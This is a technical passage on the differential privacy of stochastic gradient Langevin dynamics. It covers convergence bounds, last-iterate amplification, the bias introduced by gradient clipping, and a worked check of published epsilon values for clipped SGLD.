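The example is also extreme because the true slope lies 4.5 million prior standard deviations from the prior mean, so the prior makes the data extremely improbable. Differential privacy has to cover such datasets if the rules permit them, but the analyst could avoid the problem by starting the run near c. The analyst already knows c approximately, because the construction makes the posterior private by admitting only records whose slopes lie close to c. The gradients would then be small from the beginning, and the lag would shrink in proportion to the starting distance from c.

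Heller and Fetaya remove the unnatural assumption with a preliminary stage that privately estimates the slope, discards records far from the estimate and privately checks that enough records remain. An exact posterior sample after this stage is (5ε, 2δ)-differentially private, but if SGLD replaces exact sampling, the privacy loss can still be unbounded for δ below 1/6. The analyst already has a private estimate of the slope, though, and could start the chain from it. The theorem does rule out a general proof that a private posterior makes SGLD private throughout its run.

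### How long convergence takes

So the argument stands or falls with convergence, and the known guarantees for non-convex problems are discouraging. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization*, study distributions that may have several peaks within a radius R but are well behaved outside it. As Heller and Fetaya report it, the number of steps that guarantees a total variation distance of δ′ is of order

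e^(32LR²) · d/δ′²,

where d is the number of parameters. Heller and Fetaya call L a Lipschitz constant, but in the original it is the smoothness constant, which limits how fast the gradient changes. With LR² = 1, the exponential alone is about 8 × 10¹³. With a million parameters and δ′ = 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 10³¹ steps, and LR² = 2 would multiply this by another 8 × 10¹³. In a posterior, L is the curvature of a sum over all records and typically grows with n, so a value of 1 or 2 is far too kind to a network.

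The situation is worse if the samples must also have nearly the lowest possible loss. The distribution must then be much more concentrated, and for the hard example that Ma and colleagues construct, the number of steps they give is exponential in d · LR² divided by the permitted excess loss, so it now grows exponentially with the number of parameters, d.

These numbers of steps are sufficient for convergence, but a particular chain may converge much faster. Convergence can actually be slow, though, as the two-weight network shows. With 60,000 identical records, its posterior had a peak at a = w ≈ 3.3. Changing the sign of both weights doesn't change any prediction, so there is an identical peak at a = w ≈ −3.3. Any continuous path between the peaks passes through a point where a·w = 0. At that point the network predicts 50% for every record, and the posterior density is more than e^41,000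 times lower than at the peaks.

A run that starts at a = w = 1 and takes small steps will practically never cross to the other peak, so its distance from the posterior stays at about one half and the inherited δ exceeds 1. Convergence therefore cannot prove that the run is private, although this doesn't imply that the run leaks anything, since the two peaks describe the same classifier. Larger networks have many more symmetries, as well as peaks that are not equivalent. Wang and colleagues remark that even approximate posterior sampling is NP-hard in general, so there is little hope of a guarantee for these networks that covers every dataset.

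### Generalization bounds that assume convergence

One line of research used the privacy of Gibbs posteriors (weighted posteriors like the one above) without being able to show that SGLD had reached them. Dziugaite and Roy (2018) wanted to bound the test error of neural networks in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*. A PAC-Bayes bound does this for a classifier with random weights by combining the training error with a penalty for how far the distribution of the weights is from a reference distribution. The analyst has to choose the reference without looking at the data, so it is usually far from the distribution of the weights, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

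Dziugaite and Roy choose the reference from the data, but privately. If the choice is ε-differentially private, it cannot depend much on any one record, and with n records and a failure probability q the bound survives with an extra penalty of

ε²/2 + ε · √( ln(4/q)/(2n) ).

They centre the reference on network weights from SGLD, which targets a distribution proportional to e^(−τ · average loss) times a base measure. If the loss stays within an interval of length Δ, drawing one exact sample is ε-differentially private with ε = 2τΔ/n. In their MNIST experiment, τ was 1,000 for this stage, and the penalty came to about 1%. The ordinary posterior corresponds to τ = n, so with 60,000 images they weighted the likelihood by 1/60.

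They did not use the privacy guarantee for individual SGLD updates, because the bound needs δ = 0 and they considered the trade-off between privacy and accuracy in those analyses too poor. They relied instead on convergence, in a weaker form than privacy would require. Small changes to the weights hardly affect a network's test error, so the SGLD output only needs to be close to a private sample in Wasserstein distance. They state that the SGLD weights themselves need not be differentially private, even approximately.

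They assume even this weaker convergence, supposing that SGLD can get as close as desired to the posterior in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the required accuracy. They concede in a footnote that this hides a potentially exponential dependence on τ. The theorem also needs a bounded loss, but they describe the first training stage as minimising standard cross-entropy, which is unbounded. An earlier version of the work, *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017), computes its bounds assuming that SGLD produces perfect samples.

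Dziugaite and Roy could not measure convergence, so they checked whether the test error ever exceeded a bound, and it never did. In the MNIST experiment with τ = 30,000 in the second stage, the test error was 7%, the bound was 35%, and an older bound was 100%. They note that SGLD may have come close enough to its target, or that the bounds may be too loose to reveal the difference. The gap of 28 percentage points between the test error and the bound makes the second explanation hard to rule out.

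## Releasing only the final parameters

Many analysts publish only the final trained model and keep everything before it secret. Privacy accounting for a whole run does not reflect this secrecy because it assumes that an attacker has seen every parameter vector. With last-iterate release, the attacker sees only the last vector, and later updates obscure what an early update revealed. Each later update adds fresh noise and, if the loss is bowl-shaped, its gradient step also pulls the parameters towards the same minimum, wherever the early update left them.

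### Why the loss can level off

A normal posterior with variance v shows both effects exactly. Use full batches, and suppose that replacing one record changes the gradient by 2G at every parameter value. If the algorithm runs on both datasets from the same start, each update pushes the two expected positions another hG apart, but it also multiplies the existing gap by 1 − h/(2v). The gap therefore stops growing at 2Gv, while the spread from the noise settles at √v. For small steps the final parameter satisfies μ-GDP with

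μ² = 4G²v · tanh(T/(4v)),

where T is the Langevin time. The function tanh grows in proportion to its argument at first and then levels off at 1. Early in the run μ² is close to G²T, the same as for publishing everything. Later it approaches 4G²v, the value for one exact posterior sample.

The table uses G = 1 and v = 1/150, as in the earlier logistic regression, with h = 3.33 × 10⁻⁶. As before, one period is a Langevin time of 2v.

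| Periods | Updates | μ if the analyst publishes every vector | μ for the last vector only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 200,000 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 300 | 1,200,000 | 2.0 | 0.16 |

Hiding the intermediate parameters hardly improves privacy in a short run but helps a great deal in a long one. However, it cannot make a converged chain more private than the posterior it targets. Bertazzi and colleagues prove that if the posterior is not (ε, δ)-differentially private, a chain that converges to it exactly must also violate that guarantee after some number of steps.

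Averaging predictions over the posterior still requires releasing either several final vectors from independent runs, whose squared μ's add up, or a single average with extra noise. Bertazzi and colleagues give a privacy guarantee for such an average, provided that the averages from neighbouring datasets are close with high probability and the noise is large enough to hide the remaining distance.

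### Privacy amplification by iteration

For losses that are not quadratic, the standard tool is privacy amplification by iteration, which Feldman and colleagues introduced in 2018. It combines two facts. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are not too large, a gradient step never moves two parameter vectors further apart. Gaussian noise can hide the gap between them gradually, a part at each update.

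Suppose two runs are a distance d apart, and from then on make R updates with the same gradients. Hiding d/R in each update costs (d/R)²/h in μ², so the total is

μ² = R · (d/R)²/h = d²/(hR).

If a record enters only one batch, it shifts the parameters by at most s standard deviations of the noise, where s is the noise ratio. After R draws of noise, including the one in the update that used the record, the record's μ is s/√R. In the worked case with 60,000 records and batches of 256, s is 0.43, so 99 further updates reduce μ from 0.43 to 0.043.

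The 2018 analysis works well for a single pass through the data. With many passes, each record is used repeatedly, and adding up the privacy loss from each pass by composition again gives a total that grows without limit. Later results remove that growth under various conditions. Most are Rényi bounds, which can be expressed as the μ of a Gaussian mechanism with the same Rényi loss. At δ = 0.00001, such a bound implies an ε of about μ²/2 + 4.8μ.

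### Strongly convex losses

In *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021) gave the first proof that the privacy loss plateaus over many passes with full batches. They replace the separate updates with continuous random motion and bound how fast the Rényi loss grows. The difference between the two gradients adds a constant positive term to this bound, while the noise adds a negative term that grows in magnitude as the loss accumulates, so the two terms eventually balance.

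The loss must be smooth and strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive value in any direction. Let P be that minimum for the whole negative log-posterior. The run starts from a normal draw with variance 2/P (restricted to the permitted region if there is one), and for SGLD the result becomes

μ² = (8G²/P) · (1 − e^(−PT/4)).

The bound on μ² levels off at twice the exact value for the normal posterior, so it is nearly tight. But at first it grows twice as fast as the bound from ordinary composition, and it only becomes tighter than that bound after a Langevin time of about 6.4/P.

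The difficulty in practice is P, because the curvature must hold for every permitted dataset and every parameter value. In logistic regression, only the prior guarantees any curvature, since a dataset may contain no information about some combination of coefficients and the loss flattens where predictions are confident. With a standard normal prior and G = 1, the plateau is μ = 2.8, which is weak protection, and at h = 3.33 × 10⁻⁶ the bound is tighter than composition only after 1.9 million updates. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the plateau falls to 0.28 (ε ≈ 1.4) and the bound is tighter after about 19,000 updates. The analyst could then run the chain until it converges.

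### Minibatches

*Differential Privacy Guarantees for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Ryffel, Bach and Pointcheval, 2022) extends this analysis to minibatches and obtains the same plateau as for full batches. Its theorem assumes that the distribution of the parameters satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with the same constant throughout the run. This inequality sets a minimum rate at which random motion loses its dependence on the starting point. The constant is one over the largest variance for a normal distribution, and close to zero for a distribution with well-separated peaks.

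The proof has a gap at this point. Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, object that Ryffel and colleagues take the constant from the full-batch proof. With random batches, the parameters follow a mixture of distributions, one for each possible sequence of batches, which the full-batch proof does not cover. Ryffel and colleagues also report that their method trains more accurate logistic regressions than DP-SGD, but that comparison assumes the privacy guarantee holds.

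Ye and Shokri first analyse a fixed sequence of batches. Updates that use the differing record increase the privacy loss, and the noise in updates without it reduces that loss, so the guarantee depends on the record's position in the pass. If a narrow prior guarantees P = 150 and the settings match the worked case, with 234 batches per pass, their bound levels off after many passes at μ ≈ 0.17 for a record in the first batch. For a record in the last batch, it levels off at 0.46, because only one draw of noise masks the record's latest use. If the analyst published every vector and the attacker knew the batches, μ would reach 3.9 after 85 passes.

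A guarantee for everyone must use the worst position, 0.46. Random batches reduce the bound further. Ye and Shokri prove that it still converges exponentially fast, whether the batches come from a random partition of the data or are drawn afresh at each update. They conclude that keeping the earlier parameters secret is worthwhile when training converges slowly, and that ordinary composition adds little privacy loss when training converges quickly. Several other proofs now support a plateau for strongly convex losses. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (Watkins and Arora, 2026) describes one by Bok and colleagues that uses the attacker's trade-off curve and gives an exact characterisation.

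### Convex losses in a bounded region

Without strong convexity, there is no guaranteed rate at which two runs approach each other. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, still obtain a plateau in the privacy loss by keeping the parameters inside a convex region of diameter D. After each update, the algorithm moves any parameter vector outside the region to the nearest point in it.

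The idea of the proof is to discard most of the run. Whatever happened earlier, the two runs are at most D apart at any moment, because both are inside the region. So the analyst can pay for the privacy loss of only the last R updates, plus the cost of hiding a gap of D with the noise from those same updates. The first cost grows with R and the second falls with it, and the best choice of R does not depend on K. For SGLD, their theorem bounds the Rényi loss of order α by a constant times

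α · G² · min(hK, 2D/G).

The first term grows with Langevin time. The second is the plateau, which begins around the time the differing record could have pushed the two runs to opposite ends of the region.

The explicit bound inside the proof allows a numerical example. With equal shares of noise for the two tasks and small noise ratios, it gives a plateau of

μ² ≈ 4GD.

For G = 1 and a ball of radius 1, the diameter D is 2 and μ plateaus at about 2.8, or ε ≈ 18. Composition gives a smaller μ until the Langevin time reaches 8, which takes 24 million updates at h = 3.33 × 10⁻⁷. This step is ten times smaller than usual because the formal theorem requires a noise ratio below about 0.18. Lowering the plateau to μ = 1 would require a ball of radius 1/8. Adding records does not lower the plateau, because SGLD's noise shrinks as the dataset grows.

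Altschuler and Talwar also prove that their bound is tight up to a constant. In their proof, every record's loss is zero except one, which has a constant slope that biases an otherwise unbiased random walk. With the proof's constants, which they did not try to optimise, this lower bound applies to SGLD only if GD is at least about 1,500, where the plateau offers no protection anyway. For small GD, the true privacy loss can be far below the plateau. The difference between two records' losses varies by at most 2GD across the region, so one exact posterior sample is 2GD-differentially private with δ = 0. In the example, ε is then 4 instead of 18.

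Smoothness, which played no part in the check of a single update, is essential here because the argument compares gradients at two different parameter values. With absolute loss, two parameter vectors just either side of the kink receive steps in opposite directions, jump past each other and can end up much further apart. In *Mixing Times and Privacy Analysis for the Projected Langevin Algorithm*, Bravo, Flores-Mella and Guzmán (2025) study intermediate cases using weakly smooth losses, whose gradients change by at most a constant times a power of the distance, with an exponent between 0 and 1. For any exponent above 0, the privacy loss still levels off, with an extra term that depends on the step size and the exponent. At exponent 0, which includes absolute loss, their proof method yields no useful amplification, however large the dataset. They attribute this to a limit of the method, and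 it does not prove that such runs leak more.

### A plateau without convexity

Altschuler and Talwar suspected that convexity was essential. A loss with two valleys has a ridge between them, and gradient steps push parameter vectors on opposite sides of the ridge apart, so the contraction argument fails there. They wrote that a result without convexity would need new techniques, "if even true".

Bertazzi and colleagues found such a result for SGLD on an unbounded domain. They split each record's loss into a data-dependent part, which may be non-convex, and a part shared by all records, such as a penalty on large parameters. The gradient of the data-dependent part must never exceed G in length, for any record and any parameters. The shared part must be strongly convex, with curvature at least m, and smooth with constant L. If the algorithm steps along the average gradient of the batch with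 a small step size γ < 2m/L², and adds noise of variance 2γ/β, the final parameters are (ε, δ)-differentially private for every K, with

ε = C/4 + √(C · ln(1/δ)) and C = G²β · (2(L + 1)/(m − γL²/2) + 1)².

The proof gives both runs the same batches and the same noise. The data can push the runs apart by at most 2G per unit of time, and the shared part pulls them together in proportion to their distance, so they never get further apart than 2G/(m − γL²/2). In the last unit of time, the proof adds an artificial push to the first run that makes it land exactly where the second one ends. Girsanov's theorem, which also underlies their bound for whole trajectories, gives the ratio between the probabilities of a path with and without such a push. Because the push is never large, the ratio is rarely large either, and this bounds the privacy loss. (The last 1 in the formula for C should be a 2, since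 two gradients of length G can differ by 2G, but this changes little.)

For ordinary SGLD, C is discouragingly large. Sampling from the posterior means β = n, and a normal prior with precision p contributes only m = L = p/n to each record's loss. Even with the most favourable choice of time unit, C is then about 24G²n²/p. With 60,000 records, G = 1 and a standard normal prior, this is 9 × 10¹⁰. Composition would reach this value only after about 10¹⁶ updates of the usual size.

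The bound is so large because, without convexity, even the records the two runs share can have gradients that differ by 2G once the runs are at different parameter values. The proof therefore has to treat all the data as if they had changed. Bertazzi and colleagues note that the guarantee does not improve with the size of the dataset, and they leave the true dependence on dataset size as an open problem. Their theorem gives useful values when the noise is far stronger than the posterior requires, but then the samples no longer follow that posterior.

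Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD*, instead confine the parameters to a region of diameter D. They clip the gradients and require a smooth loss, but not a convex one. With SGLD's noise, their plateau contains D²/h, which means that the noise from roughly one update has to hide the whole diameter. For D = 2 and h = 3.33 × 10⁻⁶, μ is on the order of 1,000. μ would be near 1 only if the region were about as wide as a single noise draw. Watkins and Arora describe a more general theorem by Chien and Li, which needs only a weakly smooth loss on a bounded domain, but Liang and colleagues point out that its bound is the solution of an optimisation problem and has no closed formula.

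### Losses that preserve the past

Even with a finite plateau, keeping the intermediate parameters secret may not help in a run of realistic length. The two-weight network from earlier had two identical peaks, separated by a region that a run with small steps practically never crosses. If the early updates determine which peak a run ends up at, the final parameters reveal that effect, and later noise cannot erase it. With a loss that has many separate valleys, the final parameters could reveal much more about the early updates.

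In *It's Our Loss* (2024), Annamalai constructed a non-convex loss for which the final parameters of DP-SGD leak as much as the entire sequence of parameters. Privacy amplification therefore cannot be proved for all non-convex losses. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024), Cebere, Bellet and Papernot ran experiments in which the attacker chose the differing record's gradient. When this gradient entered every update, hiding the intermediate parameters gave no extra privacy. When it entered only some updates, their attack reached the accounting limit only if the loss was chosen adversarially and the batches were large enough.

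The analyst chooses the loss function and an attacker can only choose records, so a loss function built to retain its own history does not show what happens with an ordinary image classifier. A real record may also be unable to produce the gradients that the audit inserted. Someone may still prove that releasing only the final parameters reduces the privacy loss for a particular architecture, but until then an analyst who trains a deep network has to count the privacy loss as if every parameter vector were public.

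### The gradient condition remains

All the positive results above limit what one record can do to the gradient.

| Result | Loss | Region for the parameters | Condition on the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chourasia and colleagues | smooth, strongly convex | any convex region | bounded difference between records |
| Ryffel and colleagues | log-Sobolev condition on the run | any convex region | bound G |
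| Ye and Shokri | smooth, strongly convex | unbounded | bounded difference between records |
| Altschuler and Talwar | smooth, convex | bounded | bound G |
| Bravo and colleagues | weakly smooth, convex | bounded | bound G |
| Bertazzi and colleagues | bounded data part plus strongly convex shared part | unbounded | bound G on the data part |
| Liang and colleagues | smooth | bounded | clipping |

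Bounding the difference between two records' gradients is a slightly weaker requirement than bounding each gradient. In estimating a mean with squared loss, a record's gradient is θ − x, which grows without limit as θ does, but two records' gradients differ by exactly the distance between the records, which is bounded if the data are. Linear regression doesn't meet the requirement, because the difference also grows with θ.

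Altschuler and Talwar note that a smooth loss on a region of diameter D has a finite gradient bound, so G does not have to be assumed separately. If the gradient vanishes somewhere in the region, this bound is the smoothness constant times D. It may be reasonable for squared loss in regression. For a deep network it can be too large, as in the ten-layer example, where G was still about 2,290 after limiting every weight matrix. ReLU networks are also not smooth, so the bound does not apply to them.

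## Restoring a bound by clipping or by design

Differential privacy requires a limit on how much one record can change the gradient, even if training has converged or the earlier parameters are kept secret. For a deep network, the analyst has to impose that limit, usually by clipping large gradients during training. The alternatives are to design a network whose gradients cannot become large, to train only a linear layer, or to accept a weaker guarantee than differential privacy.

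### Clipping each record's gradient

Clipping replaces a record's gradient g = ∇ℓ(θ; x) by

g / max(1, ‖g‖/C),

where C is a threshold that the analyst picks. A gradient shorter than C stays as it is, and a longer one keeps its direction but gets length C.

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, combined clipping with noise in the version of DP-SGD that later work builds on. They clipped because nobody knows in advance how large a network's gradients can get. They also considered adding noise only to the final parameters, but without a useful limit on how much one record can affect the parameters, the noise would have to cover the worst case and would make the model useless. Their moments accountant made the method practical by giving a tighter bound on the privacy loss. With batches of 1% of the data, noise of four times the clipping threshold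 and 10,000 steps, it gives ε ≈ 1.26 at δ = 0.00001, where the older composition theorem gives 9.34.

Clipping gradients to norm C in SGLD lets us choose the gradient bound, G = C, for any architecture without batch normalisation. The earlier accounting then applies unchanged, so with C = 1, μ is about 0.22 for these networks, as in the worked case.

Changing the clipping threshold C does not change the privacy loss in DP-SGD, because the noise is set in proportion to C. SGLD's noise is fixed at √h, so doubling C doubles the noise ratio s.

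The order of clipping and averaging matters for privacy. Engineers often clip the batch average to keep training stable, and Abadi and colleagues remark that this usually suffices when privacy is not the aim. But one extreme record can then reverse the direction of the average, so the sensitivity is b times as large as with per-record clipping at the same threshold. With batches of 256, s would rise from 0.43 to 110.

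The number of parameters d does not appear in the privacy loss, but it does affect how much the network can learn. Over a run with Langevin time T, clipped gradients can move the parameters by at most nCT/2 in total, even if all records agree. The noise alone moves them by about √(dT). The ratio of the two is at most

nC√T / (2√d) ≈ nμ / (2√d),

so neither the threshold nor the step size helps once μ is fixed. With 60,000 records and μ = 0.18, the ratio is at most 5.5 for a million parameters and 0.17 for a billion. This comparison is somewhat pessimistic, because noise spreads over all directions and many of them hardly affect the predictions. It does explain why large private models need large datasets.

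### Does the published ε of 0.10 hold?

Li and colleagues used clipped SGLD, with normal priors on the weights, to train two convolutional networks. They trained one on MNIST and the other, which had two more convolutional layers, on SVHN, a set of 600,000 photographs of house-number digits. They compared the results with PATE, a method in which many models, each trained on its own part of the data, vote on labels, with noise added to the vote for privacy.

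| Data | Method | Published ε | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No privacy | – | 99.23% |
| MNIST | PATE | 8.03 | 98.10% |
| MNIST | Clipped SGLD | 0.10 | 99.12% |
| SVHN | No privacy | – | 92.80% |
| SVHN | PATE | 8.19 | 90.66% |
| SVHN | Clipped SGLD | 0.12 | 92.14% |

If the ε values were right, privacy would come with almost no loss in performance here. The 2017 preprint does not give the number of updates for the MNIST run, so the total ε cannot be recomputed exactly, but the first update is enough to test the claim.

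With a first step of 0.1 along the average gradient, a threshold of 4 and batches of about 245 images, replacing a record can shift the result by 2.5 noise standard deviations, as calculated earlier. The shift is half as large under the more lenient definition of neighbouring datasets, in which a record is added or removed. Suppose the added record has a gradient of length 4 and the others have negligible gradients at the starting point. With probability 1/245, the record is in the batch and shifts the result by 1.26 standard deviations. At ε = 0.10, this single update requires a δ of 0.000033, more than three times the stated 0.00001. At the stated δ, it requires an ε of 0.17.

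Replacing a record can be much worse. If the batch size is fixed and every other record pushes in the same direction as the original one, a replacement that pushes the opposite way causes the full shift of 2.5 standard deviations whenever the batch includes it. The ε of the first update is then about 4.2.

So the published ε of 0.10 does not hold for the preprint's settings. Real digits may leak less than these examples, but the accounting has to cover any gradients up to the threshold. The error seems to be in the theorem's limit on the step size. The lemma behind the theorem requires the noise to be at least as large as the shift one record can cause, and the first four updates violate that. The theorem turns this requirement into a step-size limit of n/C², or 3,750, but the correct limit with these batches is 1/C², or 0.0625.

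A smaller first step would satisfy the lemma, but the figure would still not hold. If the run took 10,000 updates, as in Li and colleagues' numerical comparison, the central limit approximation gives ε ≈ 0.5 even under the lenient definition.

The SVHN value is more plausible, because the threshold is 1 and the dataset ten times larger. Under replacement, the same approximation reaches ε = 0.12 at the stated δ of 10⁻⁶ after roughly 30,000 updates, or about 40 passes through the data. (The preprint prints a step size that grows with the number of updates. This calculation assumes that it falls, as their theorem requires.)

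None of this affects the accuracies, which show that a small network can learn MNIST almost perfectly with gradients clipped at 4 and Langevin noise. The privacy loss, however, is higher than the table indicates.

### Accuracy at other noise levels

Ge and colleagues tested clipped SGLD on clinical trial data, MNIST and simulated data. The trial data cover 2,139 HIV patients. The network uses 15 inputs, such as age, weight and treatment, to predict a patient's CD4 immune cell count after about 20 weeks. The average test error over 20 random splits was 0.7491 with clipping but no noise, and 0.7464 with clipping and moderate noise. On MNIST, they trained on only 3,000 images, and accuracy fell from 97.52% without noise to 97.30% and 97.12% at two noise levels.

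These small losses came with much less noise than posterior sampling requires, so they do not show how large the losses would be with that much noise. Sampling from the posterior requires an inverse temperature of γ = n, which is 3,000 here. At the lower of the two MNIST noise levels, γ is about 48,000, so the noise had only about a sixteenth of the required variance. At the higher level, it had about a tenth.

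Less noise also means less privacy. With their threshold of 5 and batches of 64, the formula with χ gives μ = 1 after about 3,000 updates at the lower noise level, or about 60 passes through the 3,000 images.

The simulations use noise levels closer to the one posterior sampling requires. A network learns a function of 20 inputs from 3,000 to 5,000 records. The outcomes contain random variation with a standard deviation of 1, so no predictor can have an error below 1. At a noise level of γ = 10,000, the average error was 1.84 with 3,000 records and 1.50 with 5,000. At γ = 2,000, it exceeded 2.2 for every sample size. Posterior sampling requires a level between these two, where the error rises as γ falls.

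Ge and colleagues predict with an average over the networks from the last 10% or 20% of each run. This adds no privacy loss, because the accounting already covers every parameter vector.

### Better-calibrated private networks

Averaging over a posterior should make a model less overconfident, which is one of the main reasons to use SGLD. *Differentially private training of neural networks with Langevin dynamics* (Knolle, Ziller and colleagues, 2021) tests whether this benefit remains after clipping. It groups predictions by confidence and measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, called the expected calibration error. A model that is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time has a gap of 0.20.

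| Data | Training | ε | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SGD | – | 98.4% | 0.0020 |
| MNIST | DP-SGD | 0.5 | 96.7% | 0.0210 |
| MNIST | Their Langevin variant | 0.5 | 96.3% | 0.0044 |
| Chest X-rays | SGD | – | 85.7% | 0.0526 |
| Chest X-rays | DP-SGD | 6 | 78.3% | 0.1790 |
| Chest X-rays | Their Langevin variant | 6 | 78.6% | 0.0833 |

The improvement over DP-SGD is large at almost the same accuracy, but it probably does not come from posterior sampling. The algorithm that Knolle and colleagues print adds noise to the gradient before multiplying by the step size η. The noise has a standard deviation proportional to √η, so the noise that reaches the parameters is proportional to η^1.5. Reducing the step size by a factor of 100 therefore reduces this noise by a factor of 1,000, compared with 10 in SGLD and 100 in DP-SGD. Their method is equivalent to DP-SGD with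 noise that fades during training, as they note.

They also add some noise to each record's gradient before clipping it, and they leave open whether this noise or the falling step size improves the calibration. They do not average over samples. Training produces a single network, and they say that further sampling is impossible once the privacy budget is used up.

### What clipping does to the posterior

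SGLD samples from the posterior because its updates follow the gradient of the log-posterior, but clipped updates do not follow that gradient. Li et al. argue that this is harmless because clipping is equivalent to an adaptive step size and does not slow convergence. Knolle et al. object that Li et al. and Wang et al. both ignore the bias that clipping introduces.

A simple example supports the objection. Suppose 60,000 records follow a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and known variance 1, or so the analyst assumes. In fact 90% of them are 0 and 10% are 10. The gradient for a record x is θ − x, so with a flat prior the posterior is centred on the average, 1, with a standard deviation of 0.004. With C = 1, the records at 10 can each pull with a force of only 1. The forces balance when

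0.9 · θ = 0.1 · 1,

which is at θ ≈ 0.11. The clipped run settles there with almost the same spread, more than 200 standard deviations from the correct value. More data makes this worse, because the spread shrinks while the distance stays at 0.89.

Per-record clipping shrinks some records' gradients and not others', so it changes the direction of their sum. An adaptive step size would not have this effect, because it multiplies the whole gradient by one factor and does not move the balance point. A sampler that adapts its step size must also adapt its noise, which clipped SGLD does not do.

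A high enough threshold can avoid the bias with little privacy loss. Near θ = 1 the longest gradient in the example is 9, so a threshold of 10 would clip nothing there, and μ would still be only about 0.13 for a run of five periods. But the analyst has to find such a threshold without looking at the data, or else account for the privacy loss from looking.

With one parameter, the clipped run still samples from a recognisable distribution. Clipping the gradient of a squared loss gives the gradient of the Huber loss, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out. The run therefore samples from a posterior that gives outliers less weight, which some analysts would prefer anyway. Clipped logistic regression also samples from a recognisable distribution, because a record's gradient points along its feature vector and clipping only changes a factor that depends on θ·z.

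Networks do not have this property in general. In the two-weight network f = a·w·x from earlier, a record's gradient has components proportional to a (for w) and w (for a). Where clipping applies, it turns them into

C · a/√(a² + w²) and C · w/√(a² + w²),

up to a common sign. If these were the two derivatives of some loss, differentiating the first by a and the second by w would give the same result. In fact the two results differ by C · (w² − a²)/(a² + w²)^1.5, which is zero only where a and w have equal size. No loss function has these gradients. The run may still settle on some distribution, but the argument that SGLD samples from a posterior no longer applies.

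The same bias appears in optimisation research. Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD*, analyse training with a fixed clipping threshold and heavy-tailed gradients. Earlier high-probability guarantees let the threshold grow with the number of steps, which would require ever more privacy noise. They prove that with a fixed threshold the method reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size depends on the threshold, and that the analyst can balance this error against the error from the noise.

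Choosing the threshold automatically does not remove the bias either. One popular method sets it at a fixed quantile of the current gradient norms, such as the median. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (Shulgin, 2026) gives a counterexample with a single parameter x. Half the records have the loss x²/2 and the other half (x + r)²/2 for some positive r, so the average loss is lowest at x = −r/2. Under the median rule, every record's clipped gradient is x whenever x is positive. A run that starts at a positive x therefore moves to 0 and stops, although the true gradient there is r/2.

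Shulgin also proves that a suitable schedule solves the problem. If the gradients have bounded variance, the step size and the share of clipped gradients should both fall like 1/√k, where k counts the steps. For SGLD, however, this schedule can cancel the privacy benefit of smaller steps. Shulgin's upper limit on the threshold grows like k^(1/4), so the product hC², which determines the privacy loss of one update, need not fall. The squared μ may then grow in proportion to the number of updates. Shulgin notes a similar tension in DP-SGD, where a higher threshold requires more noise.

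This matters less if the analyst only wants predictions. A network can predict well without being a posterior sample, and the prediction theory of Ge and colleagues does not require clipped gradients to be unbiased, though it does assume that training gets close to the lowest possible loss. An analyst who wants to report uncertainty has more reason to worry, because the spread of the samples does not reveal the distance in the example above.

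### Networks with bounded gradients

Béthune and colleagues avoid clipping by constraining the network. No layer may increase the distance between two inputs, so the factors that multiply along the layers never exceed 1. After each update, the algorithm can replace any weight matrix that breaks this limit with the nearest one that satisfies it. This correction uses no data, so it adds no privacy loss.

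For a ten-layer ReLU network without biases and with inputs of length at most 1, the bound on the gradient of each layer is now √2, and the bound for the whole network is

G = √10 · √2 ≈ 4.5.

When each layer could double a vector's length, the same calculation gave a bound of about 2,290. In the worked case, s falls from 980 to 1.9, and the steps need to be only 20 times smaller, rather than 5 million times smaller, to match the privacy of G = 1.

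Constraining the weights suits Langevin sampling better than clipping does. The updates still follow the gradient of a log-posterior, with a prior that excludes all weights beyond the limit, so the analyst can state exactly how the constraint changes the model. Clipping changes the algorithm and leaves it unclear what the samples represent.

The changed model, however, cannot make confident predictions without rescaling its scores. If no layer stretches its input, the network's scores for ten classes form a vector of length at most 1, which limits the probability of any class to 24%. To let the network assign 90% probability to a class, the analyst has to multiply the scores by about 4.2, which multiplies the gradient bound by the same factor. G rises to about 19 and s to 8, and the steps have to be about 350 times smaller than with G = 1.

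Larger inputs have the same effect because they raise both the scores and the gradients. The constraint therefore creates a tradeoff between confident predictions and privacy. Clipping imposes this tradeoff less directly because it limits the gradients rather than the predictions, so a clipped network can still become arbitrarily confident.

### Training only the last layer

A simpler design trains only a linear softmax layer on the private data. The analyst freezes a network that someone else trained on public data and uses it to convert each private record into a feature vector, which is the input to the softmax layer.

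If the analyst rescales every feature vector to length 1, the gradient bound is √2 for all parameter values, without clipping or the bias it causes. Rescaling preserves the privacy guarantee because each rescaled vector depends only on its own record. The loss is also convex, so the results on convergence and last-iterate release that did not hold for deep networks apply here, subject to their other conditions. This option is the closest to the setting in which the 2015 theorem is useful.

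The cost depends on the number of features. For a logistic regression with m features spread evenly over all directions and a nearly flat prior, the posterior variance of each coefficient is about 4m/n. A run of c periods then has

μ ≈ √(8cm/n).

With 60,000 records, five periods and 1,280 features (typical of a mid-sized image network), μ is about 0.92, which corresponds to ε ≈ 4.0 at δ = 0.00001.

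In practice, features from a trained network vary much more in some directions than others, so in many directions only the prior limits the width of the posterior. With a standard normal prior and five periods, μ could reach about 3.2. A prior standard deviation of 0.3 would keep μ below 1, but it would also shrink the coefficients.

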